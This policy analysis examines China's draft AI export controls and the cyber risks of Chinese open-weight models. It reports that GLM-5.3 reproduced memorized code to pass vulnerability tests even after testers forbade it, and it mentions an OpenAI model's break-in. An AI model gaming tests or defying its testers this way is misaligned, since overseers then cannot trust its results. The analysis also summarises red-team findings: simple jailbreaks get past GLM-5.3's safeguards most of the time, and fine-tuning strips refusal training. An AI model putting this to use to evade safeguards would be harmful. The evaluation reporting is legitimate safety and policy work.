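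Ranking works for a model that is clearly the second best in the world or clearly the fiftieth. It's much harder near the cutoff, where a model might rank eighth at programming and fourteenth at science. The result also depends on whether different versions of a model are ranked separately. American developers each offer several versions, so three of them could fill the top ten and push out Chinese models that would have qualified in a ranking of developers.

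Developers also have a reason to rank their own models differently for different audiences. When Moonshot launched K3, it said only two models were more capable overall. A company that makes a similar claim to investors would find it awkward to tell MOFCOM that its model ranks eleventh.

Because the draft controls exports, a model's ranking presumably matters at the time of export. A company could then wait a few months for better models to push its own out of the top ten. This suits a government that wants to protect China's technical lead, since old technology isn't worth protecting, and the ministry promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. Someone worried about misuse would find this less reassuring, because a model can fall behind the frontier and still be dangerous. The fixed limits on size and compute might still cover such a model.

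DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes the rules as more clearly defined restrictions for companies expanding overseas. This description is fair for the parameter count, but much less so for the ranking.

### Publishing a model for the first time

Two provisions deal with open models. The first excludes from the controls technology that has already become public through open-source release or academic papers. The second lets a company get an automatic licence to release restricted AI technology that isn't yet public as open source. The ministry says this licence will "basically" let the company export as soon as it files. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) describes both provisions the same way.

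Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which meets the size test. But Moonshot published the weights in July, so a bank in Brazil could download them without Moonshot having to file anything.

Now suppose Moonshot trains a successor of the same size and hasn't released it. The first exemption doesn't help, because the new weights aren't public until the moment Moonshot posts them. What Moonshot would have to do once the catalogue takes effect depends on how it wants to share the model:

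| What Moonshot wants to do with the successor | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sell API access from China, or offer an app or website | Not a technology export |
| Put a lightweight version on customers' own devices | Not a technology export |
| Publish the weights | Automatic licence |
| Run the model on its own cloud abroad | Export, but may qualify for an automatic licence |
| Give the weights privately to an American cloud company | Export that needs an ordinary licence |
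| Sell the technology to a foreign buyer | Export that needs an ordinary licence |

If Moonshot had trained the successor on core data, the draft would prohibit all four kinds of export in the table. Companies can't get any licence, even an automatic one, for a prohibited technology. For such models, the export rule would also restrict public release of the weights, since foreigners can download them. But few commercial developers are likely to have trained a model on state secrets, so the prohibition may affect government and defence contractors more than Moonshot.

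Until the catalogue is final, Moonshot would have to register before publishing the successor. The notice doesn't list open release among the transactions that require registration, but an open-weight licence lets people anywhere use the model, which fits the description of licensing Chinese technology for use abroad.

Under these rules, Moonshot could give the weights to everyone more easily than to one customer. This makes more sense as a defence against deals like the Manus sale, in which a foreign company gets exclusive control of Chinese technology, than as a measure meant mainly to keep a dangerous model from attackers, who can download public weights like anyone else.

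The difference could affect Moonshot's partnerships, such as its agreement with DigitalOcean, which includes early access to Moonshot's next model. If DigitalOcean uses the model through an API, Moonshot isn't exporting technology. If DigitalOcean receives the weights a month before everyone else, Moonshot would need an ordinary licence. Moonshot could avoid needing one by publishing the model before delivering it to partners, but they would then lose their early access.

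Staged release of the kind Z.ai used for GLM-5.3 would run into the same problem. A developer that sent unreleased weights to a partner in Germany for testing would be making a private transfer abroad and would probably need an ordinary licence. Publishing the model immediately would take less paperwork. The developer could still let the partner test through an API, but the partner couldn't check how altering the weights changes the model's behaviour.

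The exemption for public technology covers only what a developer has made public. Moonshot wouldn't need a licence to share K3's weights, which it has published, but it could need one to teach a company in Singapore the unpublished method it used to train them, if that method is restricted.

The ministry hasn't explained what counts as open source either. The licences for K3 and Qwen3.8-Max require some large companies to sign an agreement, and many programmers wouldn't call such terms open source. Nanfengchuang treats both models as open and expects no real restriction on the published versions. If officials insisted on something like the MIT licence, Moonshot and Alibaba might have to choose between keeping their commercial terms and getting an automatic export licence for their next flagships.

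### What did DeepSeek and MiniMax register?

On 22 October, six days after the notice, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered. In the English version quoted by ChinaTechNews, they had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", which sounds as if they had received a permit. The Chinese wording is closer to saying that they had gone through the registration formalities and completed the open release and overseas licensing, with no mention of officials granting a right.

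MiniMax confirmed its part the next day. Yicai's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026) describes a Hong Kong stock exchange filing in which the company said it had completed the registration needed for the open release and overseas licensing of several models, including some it had recently released and others it expected to release. The filing is better evidence than the social media post, which is still the evidence for DeepSeek, because listed companies can be penalized for misleading investors.

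The filing shows that a company can register a model before launching it, that the process can be quick, and that MiniMax considered registration necessary for publishing weights as well as for private licensing. But MiniMax didn't name the models, so it's impossible to say which of the three tests they met, if any. The company may have registered some of them only to be safe. Two quick registrations also don't show how officials would respond to a model that worried them.

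Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is weaker evidence. The company had published the full weights by November, so the new controls didn't keep this flagship model closed. But Z.ai would have had to register only if it posted the weights on or after 16 October and the model met one of the tests. Yuyuan Tantian's post doesn't mention Z.ai.

### Does the draft end large open releases or protect them?

The draft proposal put models above 2 trillion parameters on a list of restricted technologies. On the day of the announcement, Saillofest (2026), in *Pékin prépare un contrôle inédit sur l'exportation de ses modèles d'IA*, asked whether this was the end of large Chinese open-source models. The concern was understandable because some of China's best-known open models are that large.

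The draft would not restrict published models and would give new ones an automatic licence, so its text doesn't support the fear. Yuyuan Tantian also points out that the ministry explained what it would not control in more detail than what it would. Liu Hongmei and her colleague Liu Jing, who took part in the consultations, said the technical limits had kept changing since the first version some months earlier, and that the published draft reflected many of the companies' concerns. They now want clearer instructions on how to comply.

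Comparing the draft with press reports from July suggests that the companies had some influence. Officials had reportedly considered stopping foreigners from downloading weights and foreign factories from making advanced Chinese-designed chips. The draft offers an automatic licence for publishing AI technology and another for having chips made abroad. Either officials changed their minds or the anonymous sources described ideas that were never close to becoming policy. Yuyuan Tantian says that work on the draft began in the first half of the year, which is consistent with either explanation.

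The account also argues more broadly that openness improves safety. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, it argues, but testing one takes far less, so companies at the frontier aren't the only ones who can judge its risks. When developers publish weights, universities and small companies around the world can look for problems and build safety tools. This is a good argument for letting outsiders examine models, but a less convincing one for publishing the weights first, since the developer can't take them back if someone finds a serious danger.

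Yuyuan Tantian says that China applies the same technical standards to everyone, while American policies sort countries into friends and rivals. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* similarly relays the ministry's statement that the revision isn't aimed at any particular country. The thresholds apply regardless of destination. But the ministry also promises extra help with exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China initiated, so a country's membership would make some difference.

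Other Chinese commentators are more open about the strategic purpose. Analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) say China used to import most of its technology and now exports it too, so it needs to prevent core technology from leaking out. They also say companies can still export restricted technologies if they follow the rules. Nanfengchuang describes a new phase in which "technological sovereignty" comes first, and presents the list partly as a bargaining chip in international talks on AI. An official with these views could support open releases that win foreign users and still want to block the private sale of a training method.

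The draft therefore protects open releases for now, but it would make them easier to stop. Until October, a company that ran no public service in China could post a large model without telling any ministry. Now it has to register first if the model meets one of the tests, so MOFCOM can learn about a release before it happens. Under the final catalogue it would need a licence, even if officials nearly always granted one at once. Officials would then have a procedure and a list of companies that use it. If they later decided that open models had become too dangerous, they could withdraw the automatic licence or move some models to the prohibited list.

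The rules on cyber tools could cause problems sooner than that. The draft prohibits exports of AI that generates malicious code, but only restricts exports of AI that finds vulnerabilities. A Chinese model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos would do both. If officials classed it as vulnerability research, it would seem to qualify for the automatic licences promised to open-source AI, and the developer could publish the weights almost at once, whereas publication would be illegal if they classed it as malicious-code technology. The ministry says it wants to keep such technology away from people who might attack critical infrastructure, which suggests the stricter reading. But almost any model that writes software well can write some malicious code, so officials would have to decide how good at it a model must be before the ban applies.

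## Are Chinese open-weight models dangerous enough to change policy?

The best Chinese open-weight models can break into weakly defended computer networks in simulations, and their built-in safeguards do little to prevent it. How much harm publishing them adds is much less clear, because attackers have other tools and defenders use the same models. Beijing let companies keep publishing them in 2026, even after Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to the first version of Anthropic's Mythos in some tests of cyberattack skills.

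### What Kimi K3 could do in July

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests.

ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The model tries to turn each flaw into an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to attack, and earns a higher score the further it gets. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open model until then. K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached it for 20 of the 41 on average.

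The other test simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven.

An attacker with a 10% success rate who made 20 independent attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. But the 10% figure comes from one success in ten attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network also has no defenders, does not penalise the model for setting off alarms, and was built with a route for the attack. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, poorly defended networks once someone has given it initial access.

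K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would get less help from those models than the testers did.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A full attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far as the others.

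### How close did GLM-5.3 come to Mythos?

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article on a German AI site, reports that the model had become better at finding security flaws than Z.ai had planned. The company published the weights on 28 August after two extra weeks of safety evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The weights came out seven weeks before Announcement No. 48, so Z.ai didn't have to register the release.

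The table combines Z.ai's figures, as KIberblick reports them, with results from the joint test of K3 and an earlier American report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54.4% | Z.ai |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% | CAISI |
| Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% | CAISI |
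| Kimi K3 | Open | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 24.4% | Z.ai |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4% | CAISI |

Z.ai's score for GLM-5.2 was three points higher than CAISI's, which provides a rough check on Z.ai's figures. If Z.ai's score for GLM-5.3 is too high by a similar amount, the model would still be well ahead of GPT-5.5 and not far behind Mythos Preview.

Outside testers also found a large improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as the previous model at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (2026) that Anthropic's researchers found GLM-5.3 came near Mythos Preview in exploit tests. Anthropic has a motive to emphasise the danger, because it competes with Z.ai and its head wants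 tighter chip controls on China, but Z.ai's own results are similar.

A broader measure is less alarming. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses an index from the research group Epoch AI that puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier, which would be before Mythos Preview. The results are compatible if GLM-5.3 is unusually good at building exploits but weaker at other parts of an attack.

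The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. In a separate test, the model looked for flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that code memorized during training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The model's results on public code may therefore overstate its performance on a bank's private software. It also kept reproducing memorized code after the testers explicitly forbade it.

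GLM-5.3 uses the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), so most of the improvement probably came from later training. Liu Dayiheng of Alibaba was referring to this kind of improvement when he warned that a test at release can miss what a model might eventually do. A well-funded team that downloaded GLM-5.2 in June might have achieved some of the same gains on its own. GLM-5.3 is the most capable open model for cyberattacks, but officials who relied on size alone would have missed it because it is far below the 2-trillion-parameter limit in the October export proposal.

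### What did Chinese testers find?

Shanghai AI Laboratory's results are older. In July 2025, the laboratory's first risk analysis found that no model had crossed even the yellow line, the early warning level, for cyberattacks. For the February 2026 version, Liu and colleagues tested 13 models, eight of them Chinese, on hacking puzzles and 32 simulated environments. In the puzzles, the models quickly solved easy and medium problems but consistently failed those that needed long planning, and they rarely recovered from mistakes. Five months later, K3 completed a 32-step attack. The newest Z.ai model in the February analysis was GLM-4.7, so its findings are weak evidence about GLM-5.3.

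The other four areas in the February analysis were persuasion, deception, self-replication, and AI agents that change in harmful ways as they gain memories and tools. The last three mostly concern loss of control, which publishing a model may not worsen, so those results matter more for limiting development than for limiting release.

One finding on deception does matter for open models, however. When 1% to 5% of the training data was bad, models became dishonest in unrelated areas too. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model on slightly flawed data could cause this by accident, and the original developer might never know.

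Concordia AI tracks newer models on its monitoring platform. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* explains that the first report covered 15 developers and four risks (cyberattacks, biological, chemical and loss of control). In May 2026 Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold, according to its *AI Safety in China*. A severalfold rise in a test index doesn't mean several times as many attacks. Still, the warning came from a Beijing organisation that works with Z.ai, so Chinese officials would find it harder to dismiss as foreign pressure.

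### Why users can remove the safeguards

Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by training it on examples. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place. Anyone with the weights can reverse the change by training the model further. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples was enough to do this. Fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens the safeguards too, so companies can do this accidentally.

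Z.ai said it had protected GLM-5.3 against misuse by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training the model to reject malicious tasks, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Of these protections, only the training remains in a downloaded copy.

That training was fairly easy to get around even without changing the weights. Anthropic bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, according to its own account of the tests, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

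Some requests are also hard for any model to judge, because a security engineer and a thief might ask for the same thing. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused any of ten exploit-building tasks that came without a stated criminal purpose.

GLM-5.3's licence doesn't solve the problem of criminal misuse. Z.ai released its earlier open flagships under the MIT licence, but the new licence requires organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a security review before offering the model as a service. This gives Z.ai some influence over the largest cloud companies, but a criminal gang is unlikely to reach that threshold or to comply with the licence.

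### How much harm does publication add?

The tests measure what a model can do, but a decision about publication also depends on what attackers could do without the model. For example, if a gang tried to break into 1,000 small companies and succeeded against 20 with its existing tools but 35 with GLM-5.3, publication would have added 15 break-ins. Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations don't make this comparison systematically.

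Chinese open-weight models help some attackers more than others. A gang that can't get past Claude's safeguards gains more than American intelligence agencies, which have American models. A teenager with a laptop may gain nothing at first, since even a compressed version of the model needs 217 gigabytes of memory, according to KIberblick. However, cloud companies rent out machines that can run it.

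The danger a release adds also depends on how soon another developer would have published an equally capable model. If Moonshot would have done so three months after Z.ai, then Z.ai's release mainly gave attackers a three-month head start. Every developer can make this argument, and each may be right about its own model even though their releases together make attackers much more capable.

The case for a national release limit is stronger than the case for restraint by one company, at least until developers outside China release an equally capable open model. Three Chinese models, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, each became the most capable open model for cyberattacks in turn. If only Z.ai had withheld its GLM models, attackers could have used Kimi K3. A government rule blocking the release of all three would have forced attackers to use a weaker open model or bypass a closed model's safeguards.

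### What do defenders gain?

Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate the July break-in by an OpenAI model. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that it had first tried commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) identifies the Chinese model as GLM-5.2. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face incident* describes how some Chinese commentators contrasted a dangerous American AI with a helpful Chinese one, while others worried about what models like these could do to Chinese organisations.

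The incident is good evidence that open models help defenders in an emergency, but a model that handles malicious code for defenders would also have been useful to an intruder.

In its publicity, Z.ai makes the case for defenders, arguing that an open world needs "an open shield", and it offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. It also acknowledged that it couldn't control how people would use GLM-5.3 after publication. The model's strengths may favour defence slightly. By Z.ai's figures, it was better than Fable 5 at finding flaws, which defenders must do to fix them, but worse at exploiting them, which only attackers need to do.

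Defenders can also benefit from a closed model. Fasano and colleagues write that Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had anything similar. That helped users of the repaired software everywhere, but a Chinese bank that wanted to check its own systems could use GLM-5.3 and not Mythos. Z.ai's two extra weeks allowed more testing but gave the bank's engineers very little time to repair what its security partners might have found.

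### Which risks might lead Beijing to act?

In his August essay, Webster considers several reasons China might stop open releases. He thinks political dissent is an unlikely one, mainly because the authorities already police the platforms a dissident would need to reach people.

He considers cyberattacks more plausible. A Chinese model might help criminals or a hostile state damage Chinese infrastructure, or cause a disaster abroad that other countries blamed on China, as many did with Covid. But he doesn't expect a high test score to be enough to change Beijing's policy. Anthropic's discoveries with Mythos took skilled security experts and a lot of computing power as well as a new model. Beijing would have to believe that an attacker had the skills, money and motive to harm China and lacked only the model. China was already vulnerable to foreign hackers, so it is hard to say how much worse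 one more tool would seem.

The risk of biological or chemical weapons could also prompt a policy change. Webster imagines a laboratory demonstration that frightens the leadership, but he notes that officials could remove dangerous material from training data instead of banning open weights. The evidence so far is limited. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, but CAISI didn't check whether the answers were accurate.

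Officials may also be waiting to see what happens in America. If the best Chinese models are about six months behind, American developers will probably run into new dangers first, and Beijing could then block similar releases at home. This works only if the Americans notice a danger and disclose it in time. It offers little protection against dangers that appear only when people can alter the weights, because the leading American models are closed.

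Mark Witzke, who studies US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told the *South China Morning Post* in July that China may make "the same calculation as the US" as open models approach the cyber and biological risks of Mythos (Shen, 2026). China might find such models too dangerous to release, especially with open weights.

### Did the releases of 2026 prove either of them right?

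GLM-5.3 is the best test of Witzke's prediction. Z.ai had said publicly why it was holding the weights back, and it had reportedly been in the July talks about foreign access, so officials had good reason to pay attention. They still allowed the release, so scoring close to Mythos Preview on an exploit test was not enough to make Beijing stop it.

That doesn't refute Witzke, who said only that China "may" reach the American conclusion. By August, Anthropic had a stronger model, Mythos 5, and GLM-5.3 was still behind the best closed models at exploiting flaws, so someone could argue that GLM-5.3 hadn't come close enough. But if the standard moves every time American models improve, no Chinese release could count against the prediction. The prediction would be easier to test if it named a fixed ability, such as breaking into a well-defended power company without human help.

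The United States did not reach an especially clear conclusion either. Anthropic chose to limit access to Mythos Preview, and the government's June order against its successors lasted less than three weeks. If China reasons the same way, it might adopt temporary limits and special access for defenders instead of a permanent ban.

Webster's account fits the continued releases, but it would also have fitted a ban, because he expects officials to act when the risks they can't reduce outweigh the benefits, and outsiders can't see how officials assess either. The benefits are large. Downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, and Singapore's national AI programme built a model on Qwen, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models*.

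Two of his more specific points have held up well. The October export proposal singles out malicious code, critical infrastructure and sensitive data, and has no rule aimed at dissidents who download a model. He also allowed that companies might decide on their own that some models weren't safe to publish. Eleven days after his essay appeared, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which it had delayed for safety reasons. A Concordia researcher said this was the first time, to their knowledge, that a Chinese developer had publicly justified a delay on safety grounds. DeepSeek adopted its extra checks in December.

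### What evidence would change the argument?

The most useful experiment would compare two similar groups of moderately skilled hackers, one using GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed and the other using only the tools available before its release. Both would attack a test network with active defenders. The case for limiting the next release would be much stronger if 40% of the first group and 5% of the second got in than if the figures were 12% and 10%. The study should also give the model to a group of defenders, because a tool that helps attackers a little and defenders a lot could make the network safer.

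Evidence from a real attack would probably matter more in Beijing, especially if investigators showed that criminals had used a private copy of a Chinese model against a Chinese hospital or bank. Investigators would also need to show that the criminals couldn't have carried out the attack with older tools. The lack of such a case so far is only weak evidence of safety, because developers can't see how people use downloaded copies and attackers have no reason to say which model they used.

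Better safeguards would weaken the case for release limits. Leaving hazardous material out of the training data is the most promising method so far, and Tse and colleagues report that it doesn't hurt performance on unrelated tasks. This could work well for biology, because a model can be an excellent programmer without knowing how to grow a dangerous virus. The method is harder to apply to cyberattacks. A model that can repair a flaw in a bank's software has to understand the flaw, and much of that knowledge would also help it break in.

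## What best explains the disagreements?

Commercial interests explain most of the differences between Chinese companies over publishing weights. Officials became more interested in limits mainly because Chinese models improved, which gave them more to protect and more risks to worry about. Officials tend to talk about the dangers related to their ministry's job, but that job is a poor guide to which restrictions they will support. American policy has influenced the design of China's controls. Beliefs about AI's dangers matter most among scientists.

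| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ministries defend their mandates | The CAC and MSS ask for limits; the NDRC and MIIT resist them | An economic ministry proposes limits |
| Companies follow their business models | A company changes its release policy when its sources of income change | A company gives up income for the sake of safety |
| China has more to guard | Limits arrive once Chinese technology catches up, and cover fields where China leads | Limits on technology that foreigners do better |
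| Beijing copies or answers Washington | Chinese limits follow American ones and resemble them | Chinese limits come first, or American pressure leads to more openness |
| People differ over how soon dangerous AI will arrive | Those who expect it soon want to slow down | Someone who expects it soon wants to go faster |

China's progress and American policy affect everyone in China. They can explain why opinion shifted between 2023 and 2026 but not, on their own, why two Chinese scientists disagree at the same time. Mandates, business models and beliefs are more likely to explain such disagreements because they vary from person to person.

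### Control against speed

Channing Lee, who directs global partnerships at SCSP, argues that Americans and Chinese are having different debates. Americans argue about safety and speed, or how fast models should improve relative to people's ability to test and secure them. In China, Lee sees a tension between speed and the Party's control over information, data and social order. Speed there means how quickly factories, hospitals and offices adopt AI, as well as how quickly developers train better models.

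Lee puts the MSS and the CAC on the side of control. She puts the NDRC and MIIT on the side of speed because they carry out the AI+ plan, and local officials who want to build computing centres also push for speed. But she calls this division imperfect. MIIT helped issue the rules on labelling AI-generated content, the CAC supervises the standards body behind China's AI safety framework, and every institution answers to the same Party leadership.

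The two aims also conflict less often than the labels suggest. If one official wants a chatbot in every county hospital and another wants every chatbot to avoid forbidden topics, the same product can satisfy both. The aims would conflict if the filing process delayed the hospitals' chatbots by a year.

The best evidence of a real clash comes from 2023, when the CAC's strict draft on generative AI became a milder final rule. The NDRC was gaining influence at the time, according to Singer and Sheehan. It promoted a procedure for checking how new regulations would affect the economy, especially business confidence. Singer and Sheehan add that the order in which ministries sign a regulation affects budgets and careers, which gives officials personal reasons to compete.

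The events of 2026 fit this explanation less well. The NDRC undid the sale of Manus and took part in the summer's talks on foreign access, as Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* also notes. MOFCOM, a trade ministry, led those talks and then proposed the export controls. An economic ministry can want fast adoption at home and still want to keep technology from foreigners. But open weights serve users both in China and abroad, so we can't infer how a ministry would treat open weights from its support for fast adoption.

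The science ministry, MOST, is a useful test because it funds research and coordinated the 2017 AI plan. Its minister, Yin Hejun, has written in the CAC's magazine that China should avoid suppressing innovation through improper governance. Yet MOST co-issued the October export draft and had earlier helped issue trial rules on ethics reviews. A ministry that simply defended researchers might have joined neither effort. The export draft is limited evidence, though, because MOST may have signed it out of routine. MOFCOM and MOST have revised the export catalogue together since 2001, according to MOFCOM's published answers. The controls also apply to exports and don't slow research inside China.

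The CAC is best known for censorship, but a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2025) notes that it also guided the AI safety framework, which covers loss of control. The CAC's experts may have come to believe in the danger, but a regulator also gains influence by describing a new risk before its rivals do. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC hasn't hurried to issue more binding rules since those on generative AI, and keeps its influence through yearly updates to the framework. A binding rule that made developers run expensive tests for loss of control would be stronger evidence that the CAC believes in the danger, because it would have to defend the cost to ministries that want faster adoption.

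### Do companies follow the money?

Alibaba's decisions have followed its commercial interests closely. Webster thinks the company kept the most powerful version of Qwen3.6 closed because, unlike the startups, it has plenty of servers and other cloud services to sell to the same customers. When Alibaba returned to open weights with Qwen3.8, it asked outside hosts for a share of their revenue.

But people inside a company can disagree. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Chinese media reported in January that Alibaba's technical team wanted to release weights in full, while managers cared more about API revenue. The dispute may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, then the chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud. Both sides worked for the same business, so its business model can't explain their disagreement, but their different jobs might.

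Z.ai signed the Seoul safety commitments in 2024, when its flagship model was closed, and only later began publishing its strongest models. This shift is less inconsistent than it can look, because the commitments didn't require closed weights. Li Zixuan, a product director at the company, said in an interview cited by Jamestown that DeepSeek's R1 changed the leadership's thinking. R1 showed that a developer could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from its API. Li added that Americans don't accept an API from a Chinese company, so Z.ai had to be open to enter their market.

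Money alone less easily explains why Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, or why DeepSeek adopted extra checks in December, because both companies accepted delays that a rival could exploit. They may still have had practical reasons, such as reassuring customers or acting before the government introduced rules they expected.

Business interests can also influence what people believe. A Z.ai engineer told Jamestown in July that publishing the weights of today's largest models changes little, because few people have the computing power to use them at a threatening scale and the United States already has stronger models. The engineer may be right, but the belief is also convenient for someone whose employer depends on open releases.

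The companies can only follow their interests as far as the state allows. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) concludes that government support contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open models, though it wasn't the only cause, and that there is no guarantee it will continue. Within those limits, the commercial explanation for who publishes what is the best supported of the five. It is a much weaker guide to which laws the companies want, because they have said so little about that in public.

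### More to guard

Singer and Sheehan describe a cycle in Chinese AI policy since 2017, in which leaders loosen rules to encourage growth when they feel behind in technology and tighten control when they feel strong. From 2020 to 2022, Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and the government cracked down on the country's technology companies. The economy grew by 8.4% in 2021, so the economic harm seemed bearable. After ChatGPT appeared and growth fell to 3.1% in 2022, officials softened the generative AI rules and put off a national AI law.

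The legal scholar Zhang Linghan expressed the new mood in an article titled "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." By 2025, after Chinese models had caught up considerably, Zhang was among the scholars arguing for tiered regulation of open-source AI. The two positions are compatible, but the change in emphasis is what we would expect from the cycle.

DeepSeek's R1 restored Chinese leaders' confidence in early 2025, but the economy stayed weak, and venture funding for the country's AI startups fell by almost half in a year. Renewed confidence gave leaders reason to tighten control, while the weak economy gave them reason to prioritise growth, so Singer and Sheehan did not predict which they would choose. Officials have since done some of both. In 2026 they tightened control over staff travel, takeovers and technology transfers, but businesses could still download cheap models.

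The export catalogue offers a more specific test. In July 2025 China added technologies for making lithium-ion batteries, which CSET takes as a sign of confidence that it led the world in them. The October 2026 draft added solar technology, where Chinese companies are also dominant. In between, researchers at four state-affiliated institutes proposed three tests for choosing what to restrict, described in Trivium China's *China is rethinking its industrial technology export controls*:

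- **Necessity:** the technology is strategically important, and China leads the world in it.
- **Feasibility:** it is mature enough to control, and buyers can't easily get it elsewhere.
- **Impact:** the cost to China in lost innovation, jobs and trade is manageable.

The researchers called China's management of the catalogue "weak". Trivium China adds that weak management was perhaps acceptable while the country was catching up, but no longer is. According to The Star's *China team drafts ‘comprehensive’ sanctions list targeting US, allies* (2026), one of the researchers described their paper as an academic exercise that the government had not formally adopted.

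Large AI models would probably fail the researchers' tests. The most capable ones are American, and a foreign company that couldn't get a Chinese model could buy access to Claude or GPT instead. China leads in open-weight models, but the October draft treats their release more leniently than private transfers. A wish to protect China's lead therefore explains the solar restrictions better than the AI ones.

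MOFCOM also cited the danger that hostile groups could use some of the listed AI technologies to attack critical infrastructure. That danger also depends on Chinese progress, because a weak model would be of little use to an attacker. The American think tank CNAS (2026) expects openness and security to become harder to reconcile as Chinese models approach the frontier.

Some of China's leading developers doubt that the country has caught up with America. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, said in January that the gap between American and Chinese models may not have narrowed at all. Officials evidently thought that Chinese technology was worth guarding anyway. China's progress remains the most convincing explanation for why they acted in 2026, but Anthropic announced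 Mythos in the same period, so the two causes are hard to separate.

### Copying or answering Washington

The October draft resembles a rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025, which required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models but exempted models whose weights were already public. The Trump administration withdrew that rule two days before it was due to take effect. China's draft has a similar exemption and the same training-compute threshold, 10²⁶ operations. MOFCOM said that other major economies already control exports in these fields and that China had drawn on international practice. The researchers at the state institutes also modelled their three tests on the American system.

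This is good evidence that Chinese officials and their advisers studied American rules, but not that those rules made them want controls. A government that had decided to restrict exports for its own reasons would also look for an existing design to borrow.

American pressure has encouraged openness too. Jamestown argues that publishing weights helps China cope with chip controls, because developers around the world improve the models and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to them. Beijing's reaction to Washington could therefore explain either more open releases or fewer, so it is more useful to consider the American measures separately. Chip controls probably made openness more attractive, while the limits on Mythos gave Beijing an example of how to restrict access.

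American policy explains Beijing's public response to the slowdown proposals particularly well. Chinese officials did not comment on the American calls for a slowdown in June and July, according to Zhuang. They responded only after Amodei also demanded tighter chip controls in September, and most of their criticism was about how Amodei and others talked about China. Beijing may also oppose a slowdown on its merits, but these statements are weak evidence that it does.

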